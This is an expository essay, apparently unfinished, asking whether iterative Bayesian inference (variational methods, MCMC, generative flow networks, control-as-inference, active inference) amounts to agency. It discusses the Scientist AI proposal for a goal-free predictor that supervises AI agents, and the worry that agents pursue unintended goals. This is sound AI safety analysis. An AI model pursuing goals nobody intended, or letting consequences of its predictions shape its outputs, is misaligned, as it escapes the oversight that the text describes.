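# Does Iterative Bayesian Inference Count as Agency?

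## Bayesian posteriors and the repeated steps used to compute them

Bayesian inference revises probabilities in light of evidence. It starts with a set of hypotheses, each with some probability, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the new probability of each one after an observation. The formula is short, but for most problems of realistic size, no computer can calculate the result exactly, so programs approximate it, mostly by repetition. A program proposes a hypothesis, scores it by how well it explains the evidence, and repeats these steps with other hypotheses until the probabilities settle or time runs out.

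AI safety researchers care about this because some of them want to build a predictor without goals. A predictor here is a system that outputs a probability for a statement someone has asked about, rather than an action it has chosen. These researchers worry that powerful AI agents, which choose actions in pursuit of goals, may pursue goals that nobody intended. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a predictor, called Scientist AI, and argue that it could deliver many of the benefits of advanced AI without that danger.

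A good predictor has to search for explanations, and a search that generates candidates, scores them and favors the better ones is optimization in the ordinary sense. Much of the case against agents is a case against powerful optimization, so it matters whether this repeated search already amounts to agency or whether agency requires planning, which is a search over actions scored by the results they are expected to cause. If searching for explanations is enough, a capable predictor without goals may be impossible by definition, but if agency requires planning, a designer can specifically aim to exclude planning.

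### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a bank's deposits fell sharply last month and someone asks a predictor why. It compares three hypotheses: customers made their usual seasonal withdrawals, a rival bank raised its interest rate, or a rumor spread that the bank was in trouble. Before taking the fall into account, the predictor assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which together form the *prior*. The *likelihood* of each hypothesis is the probability of so sharp a fall if that hypothesis is true. It is 0.1 for seasonal withdrawals, which seldom cause such a fall, and 0.4 for each of the other two.

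Write $z$ for a hypothesis and $x$ for the observation. Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once the observation is taken into account:

$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{z} p(z)\,p(x \mid z).$$

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal withdrawals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
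| Rival's interest rate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Rumor of trouble | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The products add up to 0.25. Statisticians call this sum the *evidence*, meaning the total probability of the observation under the model. Dividing each product by 0.25 makes the posteriors sum to one. The seasonal explanation had the highest prior but has the lowest posterior. The rival and the rumor explain the fall equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at three to two, as it was in the prior.

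The person asking usually wants a forecast as well as an explanation. Suppose the question is whether the bank will need emergency funding next month, and the hypotheses put the chance at 0.01 (seasonal), 0.02 (rival) and 0.30 (rumor). The *posterior predictive* averages these forecasts, weighting each by the posterior probability of its hypothesis, which gives 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.48 × 0.02 + 0.32 × 0.30, or about 0.11. A predictor that used only the most probable explanation would give 0.02. Bengio and colleagues consider this averaging the main safety advantage of the Bayesian approach. When two explanations fit the data about equally well and only one implies harm, ordinary training may settle on either, but the average still includes the predicted harm.

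### Why exact inference is intractable

The sum in the denominator is easy to compute with three hypotheses, but in larger models it is what makes inference hard. Suppose the predictor has data from 100 branches, each branch had one of the three causes, and nobody knows how large a fall each cause typically produces. A guess about the cause at one branch then changes the estimate of what a rumor usually does, which changes the inferences about the other branches. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, work through a standard model of this kind, in which data points belong to clusters with unknown centers. The denominator becomes a sum with one term for every way of assigning points to clusters. For 100 branches and three causes, that is $3^{100}$ terms, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

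Some models have a method that avoids the sum, but results from complexity theory show that no method is likely to do so in general. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces these results for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends only on its direct causes. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. This is because a network can encode the puzzle of finding values that make a logical formula true. Take a formula with $n$ true-or-false variables, let a fair coin set each variable, and add one more node that is true exactly when the formula holds. The probability that this node is true is the number of solutions divided by $2^n$. Checking whether that probability is above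 zero therefore shows whether the puzzle has a solution, and computing it exactly gives the number of solutions. Counting problems of this kind make up the class #P, which theorists believe to be much harder than NP.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. In the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, David Poole and Alan Mackworth explain that the problem stays NP-hard for any permitted error below 0.5, whereas a program that always answers "0.5" is never off by more than 0.5. Dan Roth's result for approximations within a constant factor is stronger and puts the problem at the level of #P. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) extends that result to a more general kind of diagram.

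These results describe the worst case, and real questions are often easier. Dagum and Luby later found a fast randomized algorithm for networks without extreme probabilities. Huggins explains this condition as a limit on how much a variable's probability may vary with its causes. The variation in the bank example is mild, since a sharp fall is at most four times as probable under one hypothesis as under another. Inference becomes hard when causes nearly determine their effects, because the network can then encode a logic puzzle. Sparse structure also makes inference easier. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a bird flying past the office window carries no information about the price of gasoline, so an update can stop long before it reaches most of a large model.

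Many lower bounds in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, which removed the basis for those bounds. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, reports that the new algorithm also counts solutions, as does the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Exact Bayesian inference is closely tied to counting, but the refutation makes no practical difference to it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input small enough to fit in any computer's memory. NP-hardness and #P-hardness do not depend on the refuted hypothesis. They matter as long as P differs from NP, which was still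 an open question in December 2026, as *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the same blog, points out.

So a predictor of any ambition approximates.

### Variational optimization

One approach is to guess a whole distribution over the hypotheses and keep adjusting it until it comes as close as possible to the posterior. The search runs over distributions $q$ that belong to some manageable family. The natural measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and positive otherwise:

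$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z \mid x)].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_q$ means the average when $z$ follows $q$. As it stands the formula is useless, because it contains the very posterior that the program is trying to find. Blei and colleagues give the standard way out. Bayes' rule lets us replace $\log p(z \mid x)$ with $\log p(z,x) - \log p(x)$, where $p(z,x)$ is just prior times likelihood. After rearranging,

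$$\log p(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(z,x)] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(z)]}_{\text{ELBO}(q)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

The divergence is never negative, so the bracketed quantity is at most the log of the evidence. It is therefore called the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO. Because the left side does not depend on $q$, changing $q$ to raise the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. A program can compute the ELBO without knowing $p(x)$.

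In the bank example, the simplest starting guess $q$ gives each hypothesis a probability of one third. The average of the logs of the three products in the table, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.08, is −2.5472. Subtracting the average log of $q$ adds 1.0986, so the score is −1.449. The log of the evidence is $\log 0.25$, or −1.386. The gap of 0.062 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is the divergence between the guess and the true posterior. Changing the guess to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30 raises the score to −1.394, and at 0.20, 0.48 and 0.32 the gap is zero. A program that raises the score step by step ends up at these last values, using only the three products.

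We can see more clearly what changes the guess if we write the same score as the average log-likelihood minus the divergence of $q$ from the prior. For the uniform guess, these terms are −1.378 and 0.070. The first term raises the score when $q$ favors explanations that make the fall likely, and the second lowers it when $q$ moves away from what was plausible beforehand.

The output is the best distribution in the chosen family. With three hypotheses, that family could include every possible distribution, but large models need a more restricted one. A common choice treats all the unknowns as independent of each other, which they seldom are. Blei and colleagues note that the method generally underestimates the posterior's spread. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) illustrates an extreme case, in which the posterior has two separate peaks and the fitted distribution covers only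 one. This is a problem for a predictor that people want mainly for accurate estimates of uncertainty. The error results from the combination of the objective and the family, not from an ulterior motive in the program.

### Metropolis sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods keep no distribution in hand at all. The program sits at one hypothesis, considers moving to another, moves or stays, and writes down where it is. After many rounds, the share of time it has spent at each hypothesis approximates the posterior. The oldest version is the Metropolis algorithm of 1953. If the proposals are symmetric, so that a move from $z$ to $z'$ comes up as often as the reverse, the program accepts a proposed move with probability

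$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(z')\,p(x \mid z')}{p(z)\,p(x \mid z)}\right).$$

The numerator and denominator of the ratio would both contain the factor $1/p(x)$, so it cancels and the program never has to compute the intractable sum. Suppose the program is at the rival hypothesis and proposes moving to the rumor. The ratio is 0.08 / 0.12, so the program moves with probability 0.67. Otherwise it stays and counts the rival again. It always accepts a move from the rumor to the rival.

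Once the program visits the hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probabilities, it continues to do so, because moves between any two hypotheses are equally frequent in both directions. Suppose the program proposes each of the other two hypotheses half the time. If it is at the rival 48 percent of the time, moves from the rival to the rumor make up 0.48 × 0.5 × 0.67 of all steps, or about 0.16. If it is at the rumor 32 percent of the time, moves back make up 0.32 × 0.5 × 1, which is also 0.16. Moves between the other pairs balance in the same way.

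The program searches the set of hypotheses, considering one at a time and scoring each by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. Only the ratios of these scores matter. The program outputs a list of samples. It regularly moves to a lower-scoring hypothesis, whereas a hill-climber would stop when it reached the rival hypothesis.

Given unlimited time, the samples are exact, a guarantee that variational methods lack, but sampling is slower. Blei and colleagues would use sampling for a small dataset that took 20 years to collect, and variational methods for a model of a billion documents. A subtler problem arises when good hypotheses are far apart with poor ones in between, because a program that moves in small steps may take practically forever to get from one good hypothesis to another. Bengio and colleagues cite this difficulty as a reason not to build Scientist AI on such methods.

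### Searching a large space of theories

Both procedures started with a given list of hypotheses. A general predictor has no such list, and the space of possible theories is too large to search in full, so it needs a program that generates candidate theories as well as one that scores them.

The score has the same form as before. In the Scientist AI proposal, the prior favors simple theories by shrinking exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down. A theory ten bits longer than its competitor starts with a prior about a thousand times smaller, so it has to make the data about a thousand times more probable to get the same score. To generate candidates, Bengio and colleagues favor generative flow networks, which are neural networks that learn to build objects piece by piece, producing each object with probability proportional to its score. Such a network writes a theory,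 receives its score, adjusts itself and writes another. It ends up producing theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues compare the job to mapping every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Each theory is a place on the map, its altitude is its probability, and the explorer knows the altitude only of places already visited. Patterns in the terrain help the explorer guess where other peaks may be, but can't guarantee that all of them have been found. In the bank example, suppose there is a fourth explanation, that a single corporate customer closed a large account, with a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.9. If the other priors are reduced by a tenth to make room, its posterior would be 0.29, and the rival's would drop from 0.48 to 0.34. Until some step of the search proposes this explanation, no one can tell from the other three scores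 that it is missing. As a partial remedy, Bengio and colleagues suggest including all existing human theories as candidates, so that the system at least does not overlook something a scientist has already thought of.

How much this resembles the optimization that worries people depends partly on whether the program looks for the most probable hypothesis or samples hypotheses in proportion to their probability. The most probable explanation of the bank's losses is the rival's interest rate, but its posterior is only 0.48, so a program that always reported it would be wrong slightly more often than right. The most probable hypothesis can also be hard to find. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* shows this for belief networks ("MAP" stands for maximum a posteriori, the hypothesis with the highest posterior). Still, weighing all the candidates can be harder than finding a good one.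 Roth (1993) proves in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that even approximating the number of solutions is intractable for certain simple logical formulas, although a single solution can be found in time proportional to the formula's length.

Sampling in proportion also exerts less optimization pressure, meaning it favors high-scoring results less strongly. Bengio and colleagues liken the contrast to one in reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. A system that maximizes reward can settle on any one strategy that scores well, while a system that matches reward is meant to cover all of them. The difference is real, but it gives a safety argument only weak support, because a single setting, the temperature, connects the two. Raising the bank's posteriors to the fifth power and rescaling them gives 0.01, 0.87 and 0.12, and higher powers leave almost all the probability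 on the rival. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the temperature can help turn generative flow networks into approximate optimizers. Nearly the same machinery can therefore be used to sample faithfully or to search for a maximum. Changing the temperature does not change what is scored, which is still how well a theory fits the evidence and the prior.

### Amortized inference and extra steps at run time

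The methods so far can also start from scratch on every question, which is wasteful when many questions are similar. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance by training a neural network to output approximate posteriors directly.

In the bank example, a program could simulate 1,000 banks from the model. On average, 500 have seasonal withdrawals, and 50 of those show a sharp fall. Another 300 have a rival with a better rate, and 120 of those show a sharp fall. The other 200 have a rumor, and 80 of those show a sharp fall. A network is then trained to predict the cause from the observation, and its penalty each time is the negative log of the probability it gave to the true cause. Among the 250 banks with a sharp fall, the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 50/250, 120/250 and 80/250, which are again the posterior probabilities. After training, the network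 computes the answer in a single pass, without proposing or rejecting hypotheses. The search happened during training, over the network's weights.

Bengio and colleagues plan to train their system largely on simulated data of this sort, generated from its own theories. Writing down a model often takes far less than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. Because simulation can supply as many examples as the budget allows, they expect computing power to limit accuracy more than data does.

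A single pass through a network is still a fixed amount of arithmetic, and the hardness results apply to it as much as to any other method. This conclusion requires a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that training cannot pack the answers to all the hard cases into a network of reasonable size. Few theorists doubt that assumption. In practice, the problem is that some questions combine circumstances that the training examples barely covered, and a quick answer to them will be poor. Bengio and colleagues accept that their network cannot answer every query accurately in one pass, and they propose letting it spend more time on hard ones, generating explanations, arguments and proofs before it gives a probability.

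In practice, then, amortized and iterative inference mix. In a comment under *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, the writer Gwern describes a spectrum that runs from hardwired reflex to hours of explicit deliberation, and gives the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example of movement along it. AlphaZero's network condenses the results of earlier searches, a fresh search improves on the network's first impression, and training folds the improvement back into the network. (AlphaZero searches over moves in a game, so its search is planning, but the same cycle works for hypotheses.)

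The extra steps can run inside a network, where successive layers may refine an estimate within one pass, or through a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the network many times and combines the answers. The arithmetic could in principle be identical, but the steps in a scaffold are much easier to check because they leave intermediate statements that a person can read, while the steps inside a network leave only activations.

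### The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI combines most of these pieces. In its 2025 form, a world model generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its central component, the Predictor, receives a statement and a context and estimates the statement's posterior probability. The designers would rewrite its training data to keep "someone claimed X" distinct from "X is true". They also require that the effects of deploying a prediction never help select the Predictor, a condition they call consequence-invariant training. The network answers easy questions directly. For harder ones, the system can sample several sets of intermediate statements, suggested by a component called the Explainer,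 and average the resulting answers. A scaffold decides what to release and withholds an answer if the estimated risk of harm is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) also uses the Predictor to supervise AI agents. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, for example, the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences. Much of this is still a plan. As of the 2025 paper, the methods for sampling theories had worked only in narrow domains with short theories. *Safety from Honesty* states what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no algorithm for doing it. It also describes the exact posterior as an "idealized intractable target" and leaves measuring how far a finite computation falls short of it to future work.

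## How inference differs from planning

A program that searches for the cause of a bank's losses can run almost the same code as one that searches for a way to rescue the bank. Both propose candidates, score them and shift toward the better ones. Since at least 2003, researchers have translated planning problems into inference problems so that inference software can solve them. The translation works only in some cases, and the failures show what a programmer has to change to make an inference program plan.

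### Control as inference

Sergey Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives the standard form of the translation. At each time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. These probabilities are called the *dynamics*. A reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ measures how good each step is. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and ordinary planning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

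A probabilistic model of states and actions has no place for reward, so Levine adds one. Each step gets a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, which means roughly "this step went well", with probability

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\big(r(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

(Rewards are zero or negative here, so the result is a valid probability.) The program then treats "every step went well" as if someone had observed it and infers which actions would explain it. For a whole trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions, Bayes' rule gives

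$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \;\propto\; \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

The bracketed term acts as a prior and the exponential as a likelihood, so samplers and variational methods apply without change. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracketed term is the same for every feasible trajectory, so the most probable trajectory given success is the one with the highest reward, which is also the best plan.

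The program computes a policy by working backward from the last step. For each state and action, it computes the probability that all remaining steps go well. It then averages over actions to get the same probability for the state alone, and divides the first probability by the second to get the policy. Levine uses a uniform prior over actions for this average, which loses no generality because any other prior can go into the reward. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish an action that is more likely under the prior from one that earns more reward.

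### A two-stage example

Suppose the bank needs emergency funding and has two possible first moves. Option C is to approach one large lender, who will ask for collateral. If the bank posts it, the funding arrives with probability 0.9, and if the bank refuses, the funding never arrives. Option D is to approach two small lenders and then pick one. Whichever it picks provides the funding with probability 0.5. Only the funding matters, so "it went well" means that the funding arrived.

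With a uniform prior over the later action, the inference program scores C at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 and D at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. It therefore favors D. A planner scores each first move by the best action that can follow it, which gives 0.9 for C and 0.5 for D, so it chooses C.

The inference program correctly calculates that funding arrives 45 percent of the time if the bank takes C and then flips a coin to decide whether to post the collateral. But the bank has no reason to flip a coin. If we run the same program again after the bank has taken C, it gives posting the collateral a probability of one, since refusing never leads to funding. The first-stage calculation therefore treats the second move as random, even though a bank following the program's later answer would always post the collateral. A bank that drew both moves from the inferred policy would get funding 69 percent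 of the time. A bank that took the more probable first move would get it half the time, and the planner would get it 90 percent of the time.

A better prior narrows the gap. If records show that banks in this position post the collateral nine times out of ten, the score of C rises to 0.81. C beats D whenever the chance of posting exceeds 0.56. The inference comes closer to the plan when the prior describes the behavior of more competent people. Even then, the program estimates the later action in inference, as an unknown fact about somebody, but chooses it in planning.

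### The entropy term

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, reduce this difference to one term in a formula. Earlier papers had used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different computations. To compare them, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write each one as a variational problem of the same kind as maximizing the evidence lower bound. The program looks for the distribution $q$ over states and actions that maximizes

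$$-E(q) + H^{\text{type}}(q).$$

Every type of inference has the same energy term $E(q)$, which contains the log-probabilities of the dynamics and the rewards, averaged over $q$. The types differ only in $H$, which consists of entropies that measure how spread out $q$ is.

| Type of inference | What it evaluates | Entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All trajectories together | $H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t)$ |
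| Planning | The best policy | $H(s_1) + \sum_t H(s_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)$ |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | $H(s_1) + \sum_t \big[H(s_{t+1}, a_t \mid s_t) - H(a_t)\big]$ |
| MAP | The single best trajectory | $0$ |

The joint entropy in the first row splits into $H(s_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t) + H(a_t \mid s_t)$. Planning therefore equals marginal inference minus the action entropy, $\sum_t H(a_t \mid s_t)$. This term increases the value of marginal inference for each additional action that could have led to success, and planning omits it because the planner will take only one of those actions.

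The bank example shows the size of this credit. A distribution that commits to C and the collateral has an average log-probability of funding of log 0.9, or −0.11, and an action entropy of zero. A distribution that commits to D and splits evenly between the two small lenders has a lower average, log 0.5, or −0.69, but its action entropy is log 2, or 0.69. Adding the entropy raises D's total to 0, above C's −0.11. D's entire advantage comes from having a second lender that the bank will not use.

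The difference is exact, but it is also a matter of degree. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an agent receives its reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that this bonus corresponds to mixing the two entropy terms. With no bonus, the objective is planning. As the bonus grows, the objective changes continuously until, at a certain bonus size, it matches marginal inference. Many reinforcement learning systems use such a bonus, so the entropy term alone would place them somewhere between inference and planning, although they are agents by any ordinary standard.

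Marginal MAP picks the best actions, as planning does, but it fixes the whole sequence in advance and cannot adapt to what happens on the way. In a test that isolates this weakness, an agent has to be at a goal location on the last of seven steps, and a dial sets how much control it has over its movements. At the highest setting, the agent can go wherever it likes, but the right move depends on where chance has put it. At lower settings, its moves are more likely to lead to the goal by themselves, but the reward is only a third as large. Value belief propagation, the planning algorithm that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derive from their formula, left the dial alone and earned the full reward of 1. A program based on marginal MAP spent five steps turning the dial down and earned 0.33, even though it could replan at every step. Exact MAP inference averaged about 0.13.

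How much the type of inference matters depends on how random the world is. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small decision problems, each with four time steps and a single reward at the end, and varied the randomness of the dynamics. At high randomness, value belief propagation beat every other type of inference, including exact marginal MAP, even though it is only an approximation. At low randomness, exact MAP and marginal MAP beat it. This matches the theory, since both are equivalent to planning when the dynamics are deterministic. Marginal inference also chose well at low randomness. When the dynamics are deterministic and success is all or nothing, any first move with a score above zero can be followed by moves that are certain to succeed.

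Six domains from a 2011 planning competition provided another test of the methods. In the four that were nearly deterministic, the planning methods roughly matched the best existing programs. In the two noisier ones, they clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC, a strong program based on marginal MAP. Even these two were less random than the synthetic problems in which planning inference won by the widest margin, so these results support the theory only over part of its range.

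### Conditioning on success makes luck look likely

Randomness causes another problem for control as inference. Suppose the bank can cover its losses by selling assets cheaply, for a guaranteed reward of −3, or by betting its reserves on a currency. The bet pays off with probability 0.1, for a reward of 0, and otherwise ruins the bank, for a reward of −10. The expected reward is −3 for the sale and −9 for the bet. Control as inference averages the exponentials of the rewards instead. The sale scores $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ and the bet scores $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times e^{-10} \approx 0.10$, so the bet gets about twice the probability of the sale. In this model, the probability that the bet paid off, given that the bank made it and everything went well, is more than 99.9 percent.

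That is correct about the past, because nearly all the banks that gambled and came out well won their gamble. But it is a very poor forecast of what happens to a bank that gambles. As Sergey Levine explains, conditioning on success changes the dynamics along with the actions, as if the agent could influence its luck by accepting a penalty. To correct this, he fixes the dynamics at their true values and lets only the policy vary. The scores are then the expected rewards, −9 and −3, and the resulting policy gambles about once in 400 times.

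Removing the action entropy alone does not fix this. The planning objective of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues includes a setting, $\lambda$, that controls the appetite for risk. At $\lambda = 1$, the bet scores log 0.10 = −2.3, still ahead of the sale at −3. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the penalty for departing from the true dynamics grows without limit, and the objective becomes ordinary expected reward. To turn inference into ordinary planning, a programmer therefore has to stop rewarding open options and, separately, stop the program from assuming good luck.

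Both changes assume the dynamics are known. In reinforcement learning they usually are not, and some actions are worth taking mainly for what they reveal. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) criticizes Levine's framing for not tracking the agent's uncertainty about the system it is trying to control. The paper shows that a modified version, K-learning, handles that uncertainty properly.

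### Active inference

Active inference, a neuroscience theory associated mainly with Karl Friston, makes the most ambitious claim to unify perception and action. In this theory, both minimize a quantity called free energy. If both did follow from this one principle, a system built only to perceive would already contain the basis of an agent.

For perception, the quantity is the *variational free energy*, which is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed. Minimizing it means fitting a belief to the evidence. Action uses a different quantity, the *expected free energy*. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, puts the two side by side. The agent has a goal distribution $g$, which gives high probability to the observations it would like to receive, and it scores a policy $\pi$ by

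$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t).$$

The first sum measures how surprising the predicted observations would be if the goal distribution were true. In the second, $I(z_t; x_t)$ is the information an observation is expected to give about the hidden state. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the bank's goal distribution gives "funded" a probability of 0.99. The expected surprise is then 0.47 for approaching the large lender and posting collateral, and 2.31 for approaching the small lenders. A round of calls that revealed why deposits fell would lower a plan's score by a further 1.04, the entropy of the posterior over the three explanations (seasonal, rival and rumor).

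Lionel Levine points out that the first sum is ordinary expected utility with its sign reversed, if we define utility as $\log g$. The second sum is unusual because it assigns value to information for its own sake. An ideal planner values information only because it leads to better decisions later, but working that out takes a lot of computation. The information term is a substitute that is easier to compute. Levine describes perception as changing the belief to fit the world, and action as changing the world to fit the goal.

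Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, asked whether the second quantity really follows from the first. The usual argument is that an agent that minimizes free energy now must also expect to minimize it in the future, and because it has not seen the future, it minimizes the expected value. Millidge and colleagues carried out that extension literally. They kept the formula for variational free energy and averaged it over the observations that a policy would produce. They call the result the *free energy of the future*:

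$$\text{FEF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(z \mid x) - \log \tilde p(x, z)\big], \qquad \text{EFE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(z \mid \pi) - \log \tilde p(x, z)\big].$$

EFE is the expected free energy, and $\tilde p$ is the agent's model of the world, biased toward its goal. The formulas differ only in their first term, where FEF uses the belief the agent will hold after the observation and EFE uses the belief it holds before. EFE therefore equals FEF minus the expected information gain.

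The literal extension therefore gives no reason to explore. The version that Millidge and colleagues examine discourages exploration, because it penalizes information gain just as perception penalizes moving a belief away from its prior. This penalty depends on how the goal enters the model. If the tilted model uses the agent's own posterior for the hidden states, as the usual definition of expected free energy does, the terms cancel and information gain does not affect FEF. In both cases, the modeller has to add any incentive to explore.

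Millidge and colleagues accept the use of expected free energy but dispute the claim that it follows from variational free energy. They propose minimizing the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers. This objective still rewards gaining information, and it reduces to variational free energy once an observation has arrived. It requires two models, one of what will happen and one of what the agent would like to happen, whereas a pure predictor needs only the first.

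### Deriving planning from variational inference

Supporters of active inference have since found a more careful derivation. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves that an agent can minimize expected free energy by minimizing variational free energy after all, if a preference prior and *epistemic priors* are added to its model. The preference prior makes desired outcomes probable, and the epistemic priors make informative states and actions probable. The free energy of the enlarged model is then the expected free energy of the policy plus a complexity term. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026) develop the theorem in a paper with the same title and argue that it makes planning the same inferential process as perception and learning.

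The extra factors are priors only in a loose sense. An ordinary prior is fixed before the evidence comes in, but *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) notes that the epistemic priors are functions of $q$, the distribution the program is trying to find, so they change as the search goes on. The preference prior is fixed, but it describes what the agent wants, so a forecaster who used it to estimate the bank's chances would be engaging in wishful thinking. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) calls preferred outcomes "prior beliefs", which accurately describes their place in the formula.

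Even with these factors, the model does not yet plan. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove that the epistemic priors are equivalent to a set of entropy corrections, and that proper planning needs one more, $\sum_t H(a_t \mid s_{t-1})$, where $s_{t-1}$ is the state before action $a_t$. This is the same action entropy that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues remove. It has a plus sign here because free energy is minimized. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) includes the same correction in a model that also learns its parameters, and explains that the correction cancels the reward that variational free energy gives for action entropy.

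Nuijten and colleagues tested the corrections in three small grid worlds, running each method for 1,000 episodes. In RockSample, an agent moves among three rocks of unknown quality. It can make a noisy check of a rock from a distance, collect a rock for a reward or a penalty, or exit for a fixed reward of 1. The method with all the corrections checked the rocks, collected 98.7 percent of the good ones and earned 4.01 on average. Every other method went straight to the exit. During planning, every method holds its beliefs about the rocks fixed, so a check has no value unless the objective rewards information directly. In Wumpus World, where an agent must find gold among hidden dangers, standard belief propagation succeeded in 1.2 percent of episodes. Adding the planning correction raised this to 5.5 percent, and adding the rest raised it to 40.7 percent.

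These methods share a message-passing scheme and their objectives differ in a few terms, yet an agent using one investigates its surroundings while an agent using another walks to the exit. The derivations support the claim that planning can be written as variational inference. They also confirm much of what Millidge and colleagues argued, because the agent's goal, curiosity and control over its actions each come from a separate addition to the model or the objective. A predictor that fits beliefs to evidence has none of these additions, and minimizing variational free energy more thoroughly would not produce them.

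### Posterior samplers as reinforcement learners

Inference can also be translated into planning, in the case of the generative flow networks that Bengio and colleagues favor for sampling theories. Two papers prove that training such a network is equivalent to a form of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning: *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) and *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (Deleu, Nouri and colleagues, 2024).

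In this translation, the state is the unfinished theory and an action adds the next piece. The dynamics are trivial because each piece the network writes is added as written. When the theory is complete, the network receives a reward equal to the log of the theory's score, which is its prior times its likelihood, or the posterior before normalization. By Sergey Levine's formula, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with deterministic dynamics produces each sequence of actions with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, which here is the theory's score.

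Several sequences can lead to the same theory. Suppose two theories of the bank's losses have equal scores. One involves only seasonal withdrawals, and the other combines a rival's interest rate with a rumor. The network can write the combined theory in two orders, rate first or rumor first, and each order gets the full score, so the combined theory would come out twice as often as the seasonal one. A theory with ten parts would have a far larger advantage, because it can be written in more than three million orders.

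The correction gives the learner an extra reward at each step. For every theory, finished or unfinished, the designer chooses a probability distribution over which piece was added last, and the extra reward for adding a piece is the log of that piece's probability. In the example, each order of building the combined theory loses log 2, so the two orders together count once and the learner produces the theories equally often. With this correction, the reinforcement learner's best policy is exactly the flow network's sampling rule. The value of an unfinished theory, in the reinforcement learning sense, is the log of the total score flowing through it.

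The equivalence has practical consequences. Tiapkin and colleagues trained flow networks with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and found them competitive with specialized methods. Deleu and colleagues showed that several training objectives for flow networks were already known in reinforcement learning under other names.

A posterior sampler of this kind therefore has everything used to describe an agent: states, actions, a policy, a value function and a reward. But none of these refers to anything outside the theory being written. The action entropy doesn't settle whether the sampler is an agent either. Removing it has the same effect as lowering the temperature to zero. The objective then counts as planning under Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' definition, but the score stays the same. The result would be very different if the reward depended on how people responded to the theory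 after publication, even though the training code could stay the same.

### What is fixed, what is free and what the score refers to

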